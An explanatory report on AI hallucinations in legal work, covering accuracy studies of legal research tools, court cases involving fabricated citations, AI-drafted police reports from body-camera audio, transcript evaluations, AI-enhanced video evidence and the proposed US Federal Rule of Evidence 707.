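An incorrect answer misstates the law or the facts. A misgrounded answer is true, but its source doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues judge both kinds of answer against the law itself, not the documents the tool retrieved. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong state, its answer counts as hallucinated even if it summarises the case faithfully.

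These are the results, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall rate, but Ask Practical Law AI reached that rate by leaving most questions without a complete answer.

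Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single error is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's at the same rate of errors per word, its 21% hallucination rate would have risen to roughly 31%. Length explains some of the gap between the two tools, but probably not all.

A fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them, a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for a task that involves reading case law, but with only 202 questions, sampling alone gives the rates margins of error of five to seven points.

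LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that this can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A check that the cited cases exist would miss all of the following errors. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by a different judge. In another answer, it presented an older ruling as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool attributed to the Supreme Court the opposite of what it had decided in *Robers v. United States*.

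The tests ran between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after they ended. The rates are weak evidence about products built on current models. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes the 17–33% range from the study's 2025 journal version, and cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal decision, as a further example.

Hicks reports that Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, ran a newer test of AI-written briefs. The cases cited were real, but even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. This suggests that the remaining errors are shifting from invented cases, which a program can detect, towards errors that need a lawyer to detect.

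### Hallucinations that reached a court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

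The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Delays in finding cases may explain some of the fall. The database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the four quarterly figures for 2026 to that gives 2,102, which is 232 short of the current total. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin must have added at least 232 older decisions during 2026, and the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

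The database can't provide a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. It also includes only cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it. The count probably misses more failures of the third check than of the first, because a cited case that doesn't exist is easy to notice once someone looks it up, while a real case that doesn't support the argument can go unnoticed.

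The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. Hicks notes that appeals courts now quote that ruling to lawyers, and links to a 2026 decision in which the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers for fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs.

In England and Wales, at least 25 cases in 2026 involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a passage quoted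 in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

Fabrications can also involve the case file. Charlotin's entry for *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, which a federal court in Maryland decided in January 2026, lists one fabricated case, one fabricated exhibit or submission and four misrepresented ones. A citation lookup could have caught only the fabricated case.

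### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon, writes first drafts of police reports. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. Draft One doesn't use the video, so it can't report anything that wasn't said aloud. It leaves marked gaps for the officer to fill.

Public evidence of errors in such reports is mostly anecdotal. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) describes a software-generated report in Heber City, Utah, in which an officer had turned into a frog. The camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The story doesn't name the software, but any tool that works from a transcript could make this mistake. A verifier with only the transcript might pass the claim, because the words were in the recording.

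Techdirt also relays a Forbes report on Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in forms. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when they were clearly stated in the footage. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool. Neither story gives an error rate or measures Draft One's accuracy. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) notes that studies of AI tools for body-camera audio have looked at adoption and time saved, not at whether the output matches the recording.

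Measuring an AI tool's rate of unsupported claims in police reports requires the original AI drafts. Suppose a draft makes 40 claims, four of them unsupported, and the officer corrects three. The tool's rate is 10%, and the officer caught 75% of its errors. If only the final report survives, a scorer finds one unsupported claim in 40 and can't tell whether the software or the officer introduced it.

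An investigation by the digital rights group EFF (2025) found that Draft One kept no drafts. A product manager at Axon said this was "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for customers. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a newer setting that keeps the original draft, but it is off by default. Later edited versions are still not saved.

California's *Penal Code section 13663* now requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the final version, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the draft was based on.

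Even a complete set of drafts wouldn't show where every detail came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes anything, and according to the guide, the system doesn't store them. If a draft says that the driver smelled of alcohol and nobody mentions it on the recording, the detail may have come from the model or from the officer. A scorer who has only the recording and the draft would count it as unsupported in either case.

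Axon offers two safeguards against careless reading, but neither measures accuracy. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a mention of a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. Deleting them doesn't show that an officer would notice a wrong street name. The other requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, and moving words around counts as a change.

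AI-written witness statements can also contain unsupported content. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) describes a trial tool that wrote "she is a woman of average height and brown hair" although nobody in the interview had described her. Bot Mutiny reports that an English police officer gave Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Checking each claim in such a statement against the interviews would find invented facts, but not exaggerated grief.

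### Transcripts and who can check them

Checking a transcript requires the recording, and the two sides in a criminal case don't have equal access to it. Mustafa and Husain point out that the police hold the footage, the AI's output and the logs, while defendants and witnesses see them only through disclosure, the process of handing evidence to the other side. Some police staff may also be unable to check transcripts because, according to Axon's guide, new user roles can by default read transcripts and use Draft One but can't play the recordings.

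Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 published police recordings from the UK, 118 minutes in total. Each system transcribed the speech, labelled who was speaking and listed events such as a search or an arrest. A language model then judged whether the recording supported each event.

| System | Word error rate | Speech with the wrong speaker | Unsupported events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
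| Mustafa and Husain's own | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

Word error rate compares only the words, so it is zero even if the transcript attributes a bystander's "I pushed him" to an officer. That mistake shows up in the speaker column, but the column's only categories are officers, members of the public and others. A witness and a suspect are both members of the public, so attributing the witness's words to the suspect would count as correct, even though that error could be very damaging in a trial.

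The judge model's labels matched human labels for 24 of 25 unsupported events and 72 of 75 supported ones. Correcting for those error rates lowers the best system's share of unsupported events from 13.6% to about 10% and the worst system's from 29.5% to about 28%. The definition of "unsupported" is also strict, because it includes events that are partly supported or uncertain. Each of those groups accounted for five of the 25 events that people labelled unsupported.

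The test set is small and consists mainly of footage that news outlets had published, so it doesn't represent routine police work. Mustafa and Husain also used it to design the prompts, and they ran each system only once, so their own system's lead over Gemini is weak evidence that it is better. The results for noisy recordings were more consistent, with all four systems doing worst at detecting events when shouting or crowd noise dominated the sound, as it often does in the incidents that end up in court.

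Software that tidies a transcript can make it less accurate. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* warns that a language model may add errors while correcting wording or speaker labels, and that a translation tool may soften offensive language in a victim's statement. Even a correct transcript can lead to a wrong report. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening, which a report might call a confession.

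### Enhanced photos and video

Enhancement software can add details that the camera never captured. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case near Seattle, the defence wanted to show the jury a phone video that its expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals. The judge excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method and the video could confuse the jury.

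The enhanced frame has sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the camera recorded at most one of every sixteen values on the screen. The software predicted the rest from patterns in other images. Shrinking the enhanced frame to its original size and comparing it with the original can miss invented detail, as Kim and colleagues found with restored brain scans. In a video, that detail could be a sharp edge that looks like the side of a gun.

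An evaluator can test the software by blurring sharp videos, enhancing them and comparing the results with the originals. This gives an error rate for similar footage, but it can't show whether the edge in this frame is real.

Ordinary enlargement also creates pixels, usually by averaging neighbouring ones with a fixed formula that another analyst can repeat and that can't introduce a new object. The case for excluding AI enhancement is therefore strongest when the disputed detail is only a few original pixels wide. A sharpened video could still help jurors follow who moved where, as long as they also see the original and nobody relies on the added detail.

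### Proposed US evidence rules

US federal courts have no special rule for machine-generated evidence. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. One factor judges consider is a method's known error rate, which a hallucination score measured on similar material could help establish.

Proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine output that no expert presents, if Rule 702 would apply to the same content from a witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) explains that judges would assess such output before trial in essentially the same way as expert testimony. The rule wouldn't cover fake citations, because a brief is not evidence. It also wouldn't have applied to the video in *Puloka*, because an expert presented it and the case was in a state court.

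After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal. In June, the committee above it sent the rule back for further study alongside the problem of deepfakes, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on the draft in autumn 2026.

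The main objection is that the rule is unnecessary. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers such evidence, according to Williams (2026), and the American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, judges have to decide case by case how much proof of reliability to demand when a party offers machine output without an expert.
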